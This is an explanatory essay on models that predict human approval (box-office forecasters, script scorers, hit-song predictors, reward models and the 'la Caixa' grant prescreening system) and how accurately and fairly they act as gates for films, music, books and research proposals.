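# Learned predictors of human approval as gatekeepers of human-made work

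## What approval predictors are and where they decide

An approval predictor is a model that estimates how much an audience or reviewer will approve of a work. Studios, record labels, publishers, journals and research funders can use such models to choose among submissions, and software companies already sell them to the film business. One of these companies, Cinelytic, forecasts what a film will earn. Its co-founder and chief executive, Tobias Queisser, discussed a thriller that had disappointed its studio on the podcast of Wrapbook, a payroll firm for film productions. He said Cinelytic ran the film through its software with a prominent producer listed, but someone at the studio then explained that a young employee had actually produced it. With the employee's name entered instead, the forecast was much lower, though nothing else about the film had changed.

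If the studio had run those numbers before shooting and let them settle the matter, the thriller would have met a gate, a decision point where a prediction determines whether anyone funds, makes or publishes a work. Queisser tells the story as a success for the software, because the film was complicated and, in his view, needed a strong producer. But the same calculation would also mark down a young producer who was about to do well. Turning away a work that would have succeeded is a false rejection, and it never shows up in box-office figures.

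Approval predictors learn from approval data, meaning recorded signs of approval such as sales, streams, votes, citations and review scores. People buy, vote and cite for many reasons. A film may sell tickets because its distributor booked a lot of screens, and researchers sometimes cite a paper to refute it. Approval therefore differs from quality, however one defines quality, and from truth. The difference from truth matters most in science, where referees can admire a proposal whose central hypothesis is false. Even a perfect forecast of approval would not show whether a film is good or a finding is correct.

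Approving or rejecting a work also requires a less accurate forecast than accounting does. Queisser recalled in the same interview that Cinelytic's software forecast about $400 million for *Barbie* shortly before its release. The film grossed $1.44 billion. He concedes the miss but points out that a studio following the forecast would have made the film anyway. That is fair as far as it goes, since even a huge error can leave a yes-or-no decision unchanged when a work is far above the threshold. Errors matter more for works near the threshold, and for works that a forecast wrongly puts below it.

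### Three kinds of predictor

Cinelytic trains its forecaster on outcomes. Fortune (2020) reported that the company kept a database of 550,000 actors, writers, directors and producers, with notes on how large a part each had played in a given film, and used only the last three to five years of releases because the market changes so fast. In the Wrapbook interview, Queisser said the forecaster takes 19 inputs, including budget, genre, actor, director, writer and producer. A producer might enter a $2 million drama with a female lead, based on a book and planned for release in 500 cinemas, and get back estimates for box office, home video and television. The inputs Queisser names do not include the text of the script. Cinelytic uses language models for jobs such as summarising screenplays, but makes its financial forecasts with its own machine-learning models. The scholarly counterpart of box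 office is the citation count, which a model can estimate from a paper or its authors' records.

Other predictors learn from reviewers' scores. A funder or journal can train a model on its old submissions to reproduce the scores its reviewers gave. These scores are available within weeks, while sales and citations take months or years, and they cover rejected submissions too. But the model learns only what reviewers liked, so if they habitually undervalued some line of work, a model that copies them well will also undervalue it.

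A general language model prompted for a verdict needs no archive. Quilty, a startup, builds its reports largely this way, using other companies' models. Its founders pitch it as a source of script feedback and market projections, according to TheWrap's *This AI Tool Promises to Analyze Film and TV Scripts*. Quilty's score combines story, commercial viability, cultural resonance and ease of production. This kind of tool analyzes the screenplay itself, unlike a forecaster that uses only the names and budget attached to a project. Quilty gave the script of *Hit Man* 72.7 out of 100 and the verdict "Greenlight", but that score, unlike a revenue forecast, corresponds to no quantity that anyone could later check. A No Film School reviewer tried the tool on several scripts and found that it misplaced the story beats in every one.

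Reporters at TheWrap tested Quilty on four produced screenplays. It ranked *Christy*, a boxing film that took $1.3 million in its opening weekend, above *Sinners*, *Barbie* and *Die Hard*. The result reflects badly on Quilty, but four scripts are a very small sample, and a film with a good screenplay can still open badly if the marketing or release date is wrong. The test is stronger evidence against Quilty's claim to forecast commercial success than against its claim to give useful notes.

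### Reward models

Companies that build AI systems train approval predictors of their own. A reward model is an approval predictor trained on human preferences and used to train or steer another AI system. In the usual arrangement, people look at two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The model assigns each answer a score, r, and the Bradley–Terry formula, a standard statistical treatment of paired comparisons, turns the two scores into a probability:

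P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. The model therefore predicts that people will pick A in about 73 comparisons out of 100. With equal scores the probability is 0.5, and with a difference of 2 it rises to 0.88. Only the difference matters, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 0.73. Training adjusts the model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. If a rater picks B in the first example, a choice the model gave a probability of only 0.27, training narrows the gap between the two scores.

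A single score doesn't show whether each person is unsure or people disagree with each other. A probability of 0.73 could mean that everyone wavers but leans towards A, or that 73% of people always want A and 27% always want B. In the second case, a system that picks the higher score will always choose A, so the 27% will never get what they want.

Reward models and hit predictors are both learned proxies for human approval, fitted to past choices, and both can go wrong on work unlike anything in their data. A reward model's developers can show raters any pair of answers, while box-office figures exist only for released films and also reflect advertising and timing. The scores are used differently too. A studio uses forecasts to choose from a limited number of human projects, whereas an AI developer uses a reward model's scores to repeatedly change the system that produces the answers, so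 that later answers score higher. The nearest human equivalent is a screenwriter who revises a script until the forecast improves.

### Recommenders and AI-text detectors

People easily confuse gates with recommender systems, which rank works that already exist, such as the songs or films on a streaming service. A song at the bottom of the ranking has still been released, so a listener can search for it, or a radio host can play it and show that the ranking was wrong. If no one finances a film, it never gets made, and no audience can show that the rejection was a mistake. The same system can be both a recommender and a gate. A ranked list of unproduced scripts is a recommender for the producers who browse it, but if they only ever read the top five, it is a gate for the writers of the rest.

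Unlike approval predictors, AI-text detectors estimate whether a machine wrote a text, not whether people will like it. A writer has to answer the two kinds of judgement differently. In The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*, a novelist whose agent had reportedly dropped her book answered the allegation by pointing to drafts, handwritten notes and research. (The allegation may not have come from a detector.) Such evidence can settle who wrote a book, but it doesn't help a writer whose book has a low sales forecast, because the forecast is about what other people will do later.

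### Where predictions are in use

There are few public records of a prediction settling a decision, and much of what is known about current use comes from the people who sell these predictors. In *AI at the greenlight*, an article on early-stage film development, Zalipour notes that AI systems now evaluate screenplays to forecast box office and inform casting, and that studies of these systems are still rare.

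The closest thing to a gate in film is probably the deal announced in *Quilty, Giovanni Entertainment Strike Preferred-Look Deal*, which gives a production company preferred access to five top-scoring scripts on Quilty's leaderboard. Writers can pay $49.99 for an evaluation. The score determines which scripts get an early look, but people still decide what to make. Quilty's founder, Daniel Wood, told Film Threat's *Can AI Help Get More Indie Films Made?* (2026) that the company is not trying to be definitive, yet its report prints the word "Greenlight". That wording matters less than how buyers use the scores.

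Cinelytic has bigger customers, but its effect is harder to see. According to *Forecasting Blockbusters*, Warner Bros. was reportedly using its software years ago, and even then Cinelytic said it aimed to help managers, not automate their decisions. Queisser told Wrapbook that a firewall keeps Cinelytic from seeing what clients do on the platform unless they choose to share it, so even Cinelytic cannot say how often a low forecast has stopped a film from being made.

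David Ellison, who runs the company that now owns Paramount and Warner Bros., suggested at a finance conference in March 2026 that AI could let Paramount make a film 15 or 20 times and learn from audiences which version works (Barmack, 2026, *David Ellison's AI Plan*). No one has documented a film made that way. Real viewers would judge the versions, so the idea doesn't involve an approval predictor, but their reactions could easily be used to train one. Twenty versions of the same film, each with audience reactions, would be close to ideal training data for a model of the Bradley–Terry type, and a studio with such a model might then see less need to consult audiences.

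The public evidence for music is mostly research on forecasting hits, which shows what labels could do but not whether they do it. The evidence for books is similar. The agent's decision that The Bookseller reported was about alleged AI use, not expected sales.

Research funders have been more open. Newman-Griffis, Woods and colleagues (2025) based their handbook, *Funding by Algorithm*, on two years of work with 13 funders on three continents, and they say they do not advocate automated funding decisions. Of their five case studies, the "la Caixa" Foundation's scoring of grant proposals before review is the closest to a gate. The Swiss National Science Foundation uses machine learning to match proposals with reviewers, which affects who judges a proposal but does not predict the verdict. The handbook's closest case to journ ​al gatekeeping is the use of AI to assess the quality of journal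 articles for the UK bodies that give universities block grants. These assessments can influence where money goes, but they happen after an editor has accepted the article.

### The seller's case

Queisser, who sells the product, has argued for wider use in two columns for TheWrap. In *Hollywood Is Restructuring Everything Except How It Decides* (Queisser, 2026), published in November, he complains that the industry is reorganising everything else but has barely changed how it makes decisions. A senior studio executive told him that nobody at the top mandates new tools and that individual users decide whether to adopt them. If that is typical, many studios have forecasts available, but few use them as gates in the strict sense.

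He set out the fuller argument in an earlier column that year, *Hollywood’s Real Disruption Problem Isn’t Netflix. It’s a Fear of Data*. Studios, he writes, had no rigorous way to evaluate original ideas, so they relied on prior performance, the one signal that felt safe. He counts 19 of the top 20 films at the domestic box office in 2019 as sequels, prequels, remakes or adaptations. He argues that a model that forecasts revenue from the development stage would give executives financial information about original screenplays as good as they once had only for sequels, which would let them take better creative risks. AI summaries would also leave fewer scripts unread for lack of time.

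The point about unread scripts is a good one. A script that nobody opens has in effect been rejected, and it may fare better with a poor predictor than in an overfull inbox. The old way of choosing was also a crude prediction, based on resemblance to last year's hit. The claim about originality is harder to accept. Cinelytic's forecasts also rest on the past performance of recent films and of the people attached to the new one, and a less established name was enough to lower the thriller's forecast. Queisser gives no count of original films that a studio made because a forecast favoured them, so the software could just as well be entrenching the habit he deplores.

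### Individual and aggregate diversity

Whether predictors narrow culture depends on what one measures. Homogenisation means that works, or the works people consume, become more alike over time. Individual diversity is the variety of works one person consumes, and aggregate diversity is the variety a whole population consumes or produces. Individual and aggregate diversity need not rise and fall together.

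If Ana plays only a folk album, Ben only a jazz album and Chloe only a metal album, each listener hears one album and the group hears three. Suppose a streaming service then leads all three to prefer the same two albums, the folk one and a pop one. Their tastes are now identical, and individual diversity has doubled from one album to two while aggregate diversity has dropped from three to two. If each listener instead moved from the shared pair to a different single album, individual diversity would fall and aggregate diversity would rise.

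In this example the jazz and metal albums still exist, and Ben could go back to his. If a label's gate had let only the folk and pop albums be made, everyone would have been limited to those two genres, whatever the streaming service recommended.

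## How well hits can be predicted in music, film and books

How many good works a gate rejects depends on how well it predicts, and people have sold hit predictions for decades. In the 1970s, the American Tom Turicchi used what he called "psychographic research" to pick hit records. In the 1990s, the accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand said it was developing a program called Fads and Fashion to forecast the success of pop releases, films and toys. Neither venture lasted, according to The Register's *Spaniards develop chart-topping program* (2005). The Barcelona company Polyphonic HMI launched a newer product, Hit Song Science, in 2003.

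### Hit Song Science

Polyphonic HMI said it had identified 20 elements of a song, including melody, tempo, pitch and chord progression. Its software measured these in a recording and placed the song on a grid, the "music universe", where songs with similar measurements lay close together. U2 and Beethoven had similar values, according to Scout Archives' *New Computer Program May Be Able to Determine a Song's "Hit" Potential*. The company said hits formed clusters on the grid and rarely fell outside them. It cited Norah Jones and Maroon 5 as successes it had predicted, and it gave no refunds to customers whose songs failed to chart.

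Even if hits rarely fall outside the clusters, flops may rarely fall outside them too. If the clusters covered nearly all mainstream pop, the software would "predict" each hit by approving almost every professionally written song. Citing Norah Jones as a success doesn't show that the software can tell hits from flops, because a list of successes leaves out the songs that the software approved and the public ignored. Some evidence also suggests that being in the middle of a cluster is a disadvantage. *Data Reveals X Factor in Pop Hits* (Craig, 2017) reports that the business school researchers Michael Mauskapf and Noah Askin found that the most popular songs on the Billboard charts sound different from the others, but not too different.

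Stereophile's *Music by the Numbers* described the company's database as about 3.5 million successful tunes. That can't be right, since Craig counts nearly 27,000 songs on the Billboard charts between 1958 and 2016. Stereophile also described the program as widely used by big labels and "said to be capable of 95% accuracy".

### What accuracy means when hits are rare

Even a true accuracy figure of 95% would mean little without the number of hits and flops behind it. Suppose a label receives 1,000 songs, of which 20 would become hits. A predictor correctly flags 16 of the hits (80%) and wrongly flags 98 of the 980 flops (10%). It is right about those 16 hits and the 882 flops it passed over, so it is 89.8% accurate, but only 16 of the 114 songs it flags are hits. A predictor that labelled every song a flop would find no hits but still be 98% accurate, because 980 of the 1,000 songs are flops.

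A talent scout with time to hear 114 songs would still be far better off with the predictor's picks than with a random draw, which would contain about two hits. If the label instead used the predictor as a gate and released all 114 picks, it would put out 16 hits and 98 flops, and lose four other hits. Missed hits have little effect on accuracy, which would have dropped only from 89.8% to 88.2% if the predictor had missed all 20.

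Researchers often test predictors on equal numbers of hits and flops, where guessing scores 50%. The predictor in the example would score 85% on such a test, the average of 80% and 90%. This is a reasonable way to compare predictors, but no label receives songs in those proportions. Only 14% of the songs this predictor picked from the label's submissions would be hits.

Another measure, the F-measure, combines precision (the share of picks that are hits) with recall (the share of hits that the predictor picks):

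F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A precision of 0.14 and a recall of 0.8 give an F-measure of about 0.24. A model that always predicts "no hit" has a recall of zero, so its F-measure for hits is also zero.

### What the sound of a song reveals

In *Hit Song Science Is Not Yet a Science* (2008), Pachet and Roy, who worked at a Sony research laboratory, tested the commercial claims on 32,978 songs from HiFind, a commercial music database. A trained listener had heard each song in full and spent about six minutes choosing labels for its style, mood, instruments, language and other features. Three of the study's 632 labels recorded whether a song's popularity was low, medium or high, based on charts and music history.

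They then trained the same type of classifier on different descriptions of the songs. The first used standard audio measurements, the second used measurements from Sony's own software, such as the proportion of percussive to harmonic sound, and the third used all the human labels except the three for popularity. As a control, they trained a classifier only on how often each letter of the alphabet occurred in the song's title. They tested every classifier on songs held back from training, calculated the F-measure for both the "yes" and the "no" answers, and kept the lower of the two. The table gives these scores in per cent, next to the scores for random guesses that were "yes" as often as the label applied.

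| What the classifier knew | Low popularity | Medium popularity | High popularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard audio measurements | 36 | 36 | 4 |
| Sony's audio measurements | 35 | 34 | 3 |
| Human labels | 41 | 37 | 3 |
| Letters in the title | 32 | 28 | 3 |
| Nothing (random guessing) | 27 | 22 | 3 |

Pachet and Roy concluded that popularity was "practically not learnt". That is slightly harsh for low popularity, where the human labels beat guessing by 14 points, although counting letters gained five. For high popularity, the category a record company would pay to know about, nothing beat guessing by more than a point. The classifiers scored 43% and 48% at recognising a nostalgic mood from audio, where guessing scored 6%, so they could learn other things.

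Pachet and Roy found that classifiers generally did better with more examples, and the database contained few very popular songs. They concluded that the features researchers commonly used were not informative enough, but they didn't rule out predicting popularity from audio.

Later studies with other features and definitions of success got better results. *Music Popularity* (2018) reports that audio predicts several measures of chart success significantly better than chance. *Musical trends and predictability of success in contemporary songs* (Interiano, Kazemi and colleagues, 2018) analysed more than 500,000 songs released in the UK between 1985 and 2015. It counted a song as successful if it reached the Top 100 singles chart, which fewer than 4% did in an average year. Software had described each song in 18 ways, such as whether it was danceable or sad, whether the singer was female, and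 its genre. The researchers trained models on songs from earlier years and used them to sort songs from 2014 into those that charted and those that didn't. This is a realistic test of a gatekeeping model, because a label choosing next year's releases can also learn only from past songs.

Using sound alone, the models were right about 74% of the time on a test set with 526 songs of each kind. Training on recent years worked best and adding decades of older songs didn't help, which the researchers took as a sign that musical fashions are short-lived. (Cinelytic's habit of using only the last few years of films makes sense on the same grounds.)

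The full data for 2014 had 13,592 songs that didn't chart. If a model with 74% accuracy made errors equally often on both kinds of song, it would flag about 3,900 of the year's songs as hits, and roughly one in ten of those would have charted. Some of the accuracy would also come from cases a label could judge without software. The songs that didn't chart included classical and jazz recordings, which rarely reach the singles chart, and the models had genre as an input.

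### What fame and early streams add

Interiano and colleagues then added an input for whether the artist had charted in the previous five years, and the models' accuracy rose to as much as 86%. Depending on the year, between 51% and 68% of charting songs came from such artists, against 2% or less of the other songs. These shares imply that a much cruder rule that picked every song by a recent chart artist, ignoring the music, would score at least 74% on a balanced test, about the same as the models that used only sound. The 2% looks low, given that chart artists also release album tracks that never chart, so the rule might do worse with cleaner data. Used as a gate, the rule would reject between a third and a half of the songs that went on to chart, including every hit by a newcomer.

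Success on streaming services is an even stronger clue. *Beyond the Hook* (Mountzouris, 2025) reports 90.0% accuracy at telling songs that entered the Billboard Hot 100 from songs that didn't. The model correctly identified 98.6% of the charting songs and 81.3% of the others. The overall accuracy is midway between those figures, so the test set must have contained about equal numbers of each. If only 20 of 1,000 songs were hits, the same model would pick about 203 songs, including nearly all 20 hits. Streaming popularity was by far the strongest input, and an unreleased song has none, so the model can't help a label decide what to release, though it may help someone choose which released songs to promote.

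AI-generated songs offer a better test of sound alone, because they usually come without a famous artist or a label's marketing budget. Husain and Herremans (2026), in *APEX*, trained a model on the audio of about 211,000 songs from the generators Suno and Udio. To measure popularity, they took each song's percentile rank by number of streams, p, and converted it to a score between 0 and 100:

score = 100 × (p/100)^3.106

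The exponent gives a song at the 80th percentile a score of 50 and the median song a score of about 12, so only the most-streamed songs score highly. Likes were scored the same way. On about 25,000 songs kept out of training, the best versions of the model reached a correlation of 0.35 with the streams score and 0.41 with the likes score. Squaring these correlations shows that a straight-line fit explains about 12% of the variation in the streams score and 17% in the likes score. The typical error for streams was 21 points out of 100.

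This is probably the best evidence here that sound alone carries some information about popularity, but not much. The test set is large, and the result held across 24 versions of the model. But Husain and Herremans removed songs with no streams, which a gatekeeper would also have to judge. They suggest that other systems could train on the popularity score, which would make it a reward model for music generators.

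A company can't easily check most of this research against its own catalogue. *Predicting Audio Popularity* (2026) notes that most studies rely on proprietary platforms or on datasets without the raw audio.

### The study that claimed 97%

In 2023 a much higher number made the news. Merritt, Gaffuri and Zak (2023), in *Accurately predicting hit songs using neurophysiology and machine learning*, reported that they could classify hits and flops with 97% accuracy from listeners' bodily responses. They fitted 33 people with heart sensors and played them 24 recent songs. A streaming service had chosen the songs, 13 of them hits with more than 700,000 streams and 11 of them flops. Commercial software turned the heart data into a measure called "immersion", which is supposed to combine attention and emotional response. Zak co-founded the company that sells the software and serves as its "chief immersion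 officer", according to Scientific American's *Can Your Body’s Response to Music Predict Hit Songs?*

The researchers averaged the data over listeners, which left one row for each of the 24 songs. A simple statistical model using two measures identified 69% of the hits and 62% of the flops. Calling every song a hit would have been right 54% of the time. Since 24 rows are too few for machine learning, the researchers generated 10,000 artificial rows with the same statistical patterns as the real ones. They trained a combination of machine-learning models on half of the artificial rows and got the 97% by testing it on the other half.

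The training and test data came from the same 24 songs. Information had leaked from one to the other, so a model could do well by recognising songs it had in effect already seen. Nearly all the weight in the combined model went to a method that classifies each case by the three most similar cases in the training data, which works extremely well when the test set is full of near-copies. Researchers at Princeton University reanalysed the data and found that accuracy was little better than random once they corrected the error, though they could reach 100% with the artificial data.

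Merritt and colleagues also tried their model on the 24 original songs and got 23 right, but the training data came from those same songs. They acknowledge that they had no outside songs to test it on and that it might have overfitted, meaning that it learned quirks of these songs that others don't share. Stefan Koelsch, a neuroscientist not involved in the study, told Scientific American that the immersion measure itself needs more validation.

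In a less publicised result from the same paper, listeners' ratings of songs they already knew correlated with the songs' number of streams. When they didn't know the songs, they gave hits an average of 4.49 out of 10 and flops an average of 4.48. With only 24 songs this is weak evidence, but it would make sense if people come to like songs partly by hearing them repeatedly, and hear already popular songs more often.

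### The Music Lab experiment

A released song has only one history, so no one can tell from the charts how much of its success was luck. To address this, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, built a small music market and ran it several times. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and showed them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants chose which songs to play, rated each from one to five stars while listening, and could then download it.

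The researchers randomly assigned some participants to an independent group, which saw only the names of the songs and bands. They divided the rest at random among eight separate "worlds", where participants could also see how many times earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every world had the same kind of audience and the same songs, all starting with zero downloads, so any differences that emerged between worlds had to come from chance and from people influencing each other.

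The experiment ran twice. In the first run, the songs appeared in a grid in random order, with their download counts beside them. In the second, participants in the eight worlds saw the songs in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, which made other people's choices much more noticeable.

Salganik and colleagues measured a song's success by its share of all downloads in a world. They measured its unpredictability by averaging the difference in its share between every pair of worlds. If a song won 2% of downloads in one world, 5% in another and 11% in a third, the differences would be 3, 6 and 9 percentage points and its unpredictability would be 6 points. Shares would vary a little even without social influence, so the researchers also split the independent group in half at random 1,000 times and measured how much shares differed between the halves.

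Songs' shares of downloads differed more between the eight worlds than between the random halves, and the gap was larger in the second run. Success was also more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group, with popular songs getting a larger share of downloads and unpopular songs a smaller one. The researchers used a song's share in the independent group as a measure of its quality. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. Songs of middling quality varied most in rank from world to world, while the best songs varied most in market share, since a strong song could do fairly well in one world and dominate the market in another.

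This puts a ceiling on any predictor that looks only at the song. The song is identical in all eight worlds, so the predictor has to make the same forecast for each of them. If a song takes 2% of downloads in four worlds and 10% in the other four, the best single forecast is 6%, and it will be off by four points every time. In general, with S for success:

variance of S = variance between songs' average outcomes + average variance of the same song's outcomes across worlds

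A predictor that uses only a song's content can explain at most the part of the song's success that depends on that content. More data or a better model won't help it predict the rest, because the information isn't in the song.

The experiment doesn't establish the upper limit on predicting hits in the real music business. Salganik and colleagues expected marketing, reviews and media attention to make social influence far stronger there, so the songs themselves would be less informative. But a label knows its own marketing budget and how famous the artist is, so it can foresee some of the success that would look like luck to someone judging only the recording. This is one reason Interiano and colleagues' models improved so much when given information about the artist's past hits. A gate can still be used to pick out the strongest and weakest songs, and it can do better than chance on average.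 It will probably do worst with the large group in the middle, where accepted and rejected songs often differ very little.

Once a song is out, early sales show whether it is catching on in its particular market, so forecasting gets easier. In retrospect, its success then looks more predictable than it was. Salganik and colleagues suggest that experts fail to pick hits mainly because of how markets work, not because they are incompetent.

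Forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up study, gave 12,207 participants a similar market with the popularity ranking reversed. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. A label that spent its marketing budget on the songs with the highest forecasts could have the same effect, and the resulting sales would make its forecasts look more accurate than they were.

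### Books

The evidence on books is thinner. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review of forecasting research, describes work by Shulman and colleagues on the limits of prediction on Last.fm (music), Flickr (photos), Twitter and Goodreads, where readers log and rate books. Goodreads data can help forecast whether a book already available to readers will keep spreading, but an editor considering an unpublished manuscript has no such data.

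An editor has the text and the author's sales record, which roughly correspond to a song's audio and an artist's past hits. If books behave like music, the sales record will predict success better than the text, and a predictor that relied on it would have most trouble with first novels, whose authors have no such record. This is an inference from songs. Choosing a novel takes much more time and money than downloading a free track, so other people's choices might influence readers either more or less than they influence listeners.

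### Film and television

Merritt and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, write that predictions of hit films have been no better than a coin flip, even when they account for the director, stars, budget, release date and whether the film is a sequel.

ScriptBook, an Antwerp company founded in 2015, claimed to do much better from the screenplay alone. A user uploaded a script and about five minutes later received an analysis of the characters, a likely audience and a box-office forecast. Best Practice AI's *ScriptBook produces financial forecasts for films based on their scripts* repeats the company's claim that its system has an 84% success rate when it says that a studio should make a script, three times the human rate. If this means that 84% of the scripts it recommends succeed (its precision), then only about 28% of the scripts people choose do. The account doesn't define success or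 give the number of scripts behind the percentage.

It does describe one test, on 62 films that Sony had released over a certain period. Of these, 32 lost money, and ScriptBook's system retroactively identified 22 of the 32 as failures and approved the other ten. Even if it also approved all 30 films that didn't lose money, only 30 of its 40 approvals, or 75%, would have been successes. The 84% must come from other films or a different definition of success, unless the company was quoting overall accuracy. That is possible, because 30 correct approvals and 22 correct rejections would make the system right about 52 of the 62 films, or 84%. The comparison with humans doesn't fit these films either, since 48% of the films that Sony's executives chose didn't lose money.

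The account also omits how many of the 30 better films the system marked as failures. The result was excellent if it marked none, but if it marked 20 or 21, it was flagging good and bad films at about the same rate and had no skill. ScriptBook trained the system on 6,500 existing scripts, and if those included the Sony films, the test had the same kind of data leak as the 97% study.

The cable company Comcast has tried using general language models to predict, before much viewing data exists, which new films on its platform will become popular. In *Predicting Movie Hits Before They Happen with LLMs*, Agah, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave versions of Llama, Meta's open-weight language model, a list of newly released films with details such as genre, synopsis, cast and awards, and asked for a ranking with reasons. The films came out 6 to 12 months after the models' training data ended, so that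 data could not include how well they had done.

For comparison, the researchers built a simpler system that ranked films by how closely their descriptions resembled those of recently popular titles. It put the most popular film first twice as often as random ordering did. The largest Llama model, given all the details, did 28% better than the simpler system, or roughly two and a half times as well as random ordering. The paper doesn't give the length of the lists, which determines how often the model was right. With ten films on a list, random ordering would be right 10% of the time and the model about 26%. With 50 films, the model would be right about 5% of the time.

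The model's accuracy depended heavily on which details it was given about each film. With genre alone, it found the top film 80% less often than the simpler system. With a synopsis and other descriptions of the content added, it still did so 17% less often, and it did better only when the researchers included the cast, crew and awards. As in music, a good part of the forecast seems to depend on who is involved. Newer language models might well do better than these versions of Llama. Comcast's researchers say they hope to help editors promote existing films that might otherwise go unnoticed, which is a gentler aim than gatekeeping.

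In a study published in 2025, Anthony Palomba of the University of Virginia used the words that characters speak to model television episodes' Nielsen ratings. He collected subtitles for more than 25,000 episodes of 228 series and measured features such as sentence length, emotional tone and how confident the characters sounded. Models for whole genres explained up to 50% of the variation in viewership, and models for single series explained about 41%. The models for *Breaking Bad*, *Madam Secretary* and *Young Sheldon* explained between 86% and 89%.

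Palomba suggests that studios could use such models to decide which scripts to make, but this goes well beyond the data. People decide to watch an episode before they have heard its dialogue, so the words can't have drawn that first audience directly. They may reflect what viewers thought of earlier episodes, or how far along the series was. If a show's audience grew over several seasons while its writing became darker, a model could link dark dialogue to high ratings even if the growth had another cause. Every series in the study was also already on air, with a cast and a channel, so the results are of little use for judging a pilot script from an unknown writer.

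Procedural dramas such as *CSI* and *Cold Case* were much easier to forecast than comedies such as *Modern Family* and *30 Rock*. Palomba attributes this to the procedurals' formulaic rhythms and recurring patterns of dialogue, although one of his best results was for a comedy, *Young Sheldon*. A show that is easy to forecast isn't necessarily popular, since a model can also reliably predict that a show will do badly. But if two projects had the same forecast, a cautious studio might prefer the one whose forecast was more reliable, which on these results would usually be the procedural.

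## Screening research proposals and papers

Research funders are better placed than record labels to train an approval predictor, because their reviewers score unfunded proposals too. Funders also have a pressing reason to want one. Competitive applications to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which oversees the British government's research funding, have nearly doubled since 2017, while the success rate has fallen from 36% to 19%, according to Thorne, James and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*. AI tools that make applications easier to write partly explain this, but Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, also points to tighter finances, which leave researchers competing for fewer opportunities. Reviewers decline about nine in ten of UKRI's requests, according to a personal communication cited by Sandström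 and Thelwall (2026) in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*

### How the "la Caixa" gate works

The "la Caixa" Foundation, a large charity in Barcelona, runs the best-documented screening system in research funding. Its main biomedical programme gives three-year grants of up to €1 million to researchers in Spain and Portugal. It gets 500 to 700 applications a year and funds roughly one in 20. About 200 reviewers score the proposals remotely on a scale from 1 to 8, and around 80 applicants go on to interviews.

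The foundation added its gate in front of this process. Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues (2024) describe how it works in *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals*. They all work for the foundation or the firms that supplied the system, so they aren't neutral, but they are open about its errors.

The foundation built the gate by training three language models on the full texts of proposals from earlier calls and the scores reviewers had given them. These are small models made for biomedical text that sort documents into categories instead of writing answers. They receive no personal details about the applicants or information about their institutions. For the 2023 call, proposals that had scored below 5.54 formed the bottom class, those between 5.54 and 6.19 the middle class, and those above 6.19 the top class. This is a coarse way to use the scores, because a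 proposal that scored 5.5 counts the same in training as one that scored 2.

The three models classify each new proposal independently. If all three put it in the bottom class, two people who have served on the programme's selection committees take a quick look at it. They reject it only if neither has a reasonable doubt. All other proposals go to full review.

The foundation has good reason to make rejection this hard, because it may miss a good project if it rejects a strong proposal, whereas reviewing a weak one only takes some of the reviewers' time. Leaving out the two human reviewers might also violate European data protection law, which gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing.

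### The hidden trial and the live rounds

In 2022 the foundation tested the screening system in secret. The models and the two reviewers judged proposals, but every eligible proposal still went through the ordinary process, so the foundation could see afterwards what it would have lost by using the system. It began using the system in 2023. Figures for 2025 come from Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, a digest of an article in Nature.

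| Round | Proposals | Flagged by all three models | Rescued by reviewers | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (hidden trial) | 546 | 116 | 30 | 86, on paper only |
| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 | 63 |
| 2025 | 714 | 122 | 46 | 76 |

One of the 86 proposals that the gate would have dropped in 2022 won a grant. If the foundation funded about 30 of the 546 proposals, in line with its usual success rate, dropping 86 at random would have lost four or five winners on average, and one or none only about 4% of the time. The gate therefore probably did better than chance, although the evidence is a single round with few winners. None of the 30 rescued proposals reached an interview, so the reviewers' caution saved no winning proposals in that round.

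Requiring all three models to put a proposal in the bottom class greatly reduced the number flagged. Requiring only two would have flagged 160 proposals, and requiring only one would have flagged 216. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues think a looser rule might also have worked. In 2023, only one of the proposals flagged by one or two models reached an interview, and it didn't win a grant.

In 2023, too, one rescued proposal reached an interview without success. No one fully reviewed the 63 dropped proposals or the 76 dropped in 2025, so how they would have done is unknown. Bouzón-Arnáiz of the foundation nevertheless told Nature, as Briefly quotes her, "We are taking away proposals that have no chance of being finally selected." This claim did not hold in the only round that could test it, because one such proposal had been selected.

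Reviewers rescued 26% of flagged proposals in the trial, 36% in 2023 and 38% in 2025. They may have become more careful after learning about the winner they had missed, or the models may have started flagging better proposals. The second explanation would be more worrying, but these totals aren't enough to tell which is right.

The screening saves only a modest amount of reviewing. Rejecting 76 proposals in 2025 took 244 quick reads, two for each of the 122 flagged proposals. It saved 228 full reviews, if each rejected proposal would otherwise have had the three detailed reviews that Sandström and Thelwall describe. That is worthwhile if a quick read takes much less time than a full review, but specialists still reviewed 638 proposals, of which the foundation funded 34.

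When the foundation presented the trial's results to the people who had done the quick reads, many of them doubted that the gate was worth the trouble. Some suggested a lottery among the proposals that passed the first screening, which they thought would be cheaper and fair. The foundation objected that about 30% of the proposals that reach peer review are still immature, so a lottery might fund some of them. It also values its interviews, which change the order considerably. In 2020, proposals moved by an average of almost four places out of 12 between the remote scores and the panel's ranking. The foundation hopes that larger programmes will adopt the method, but it couldn't use it in its own innovation programme because there were too few past proposals and their format and criteria varied too much.

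### Proposals that look unlike past winners

The models measure statistical similarities between a new proposal and old ones, and have no criteria for good science. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues warn that the models may flag a good proposal because it is unusually innovative or is worded differently from past successes. The researchers leave it to the two human reviewers to recognise such proposals.

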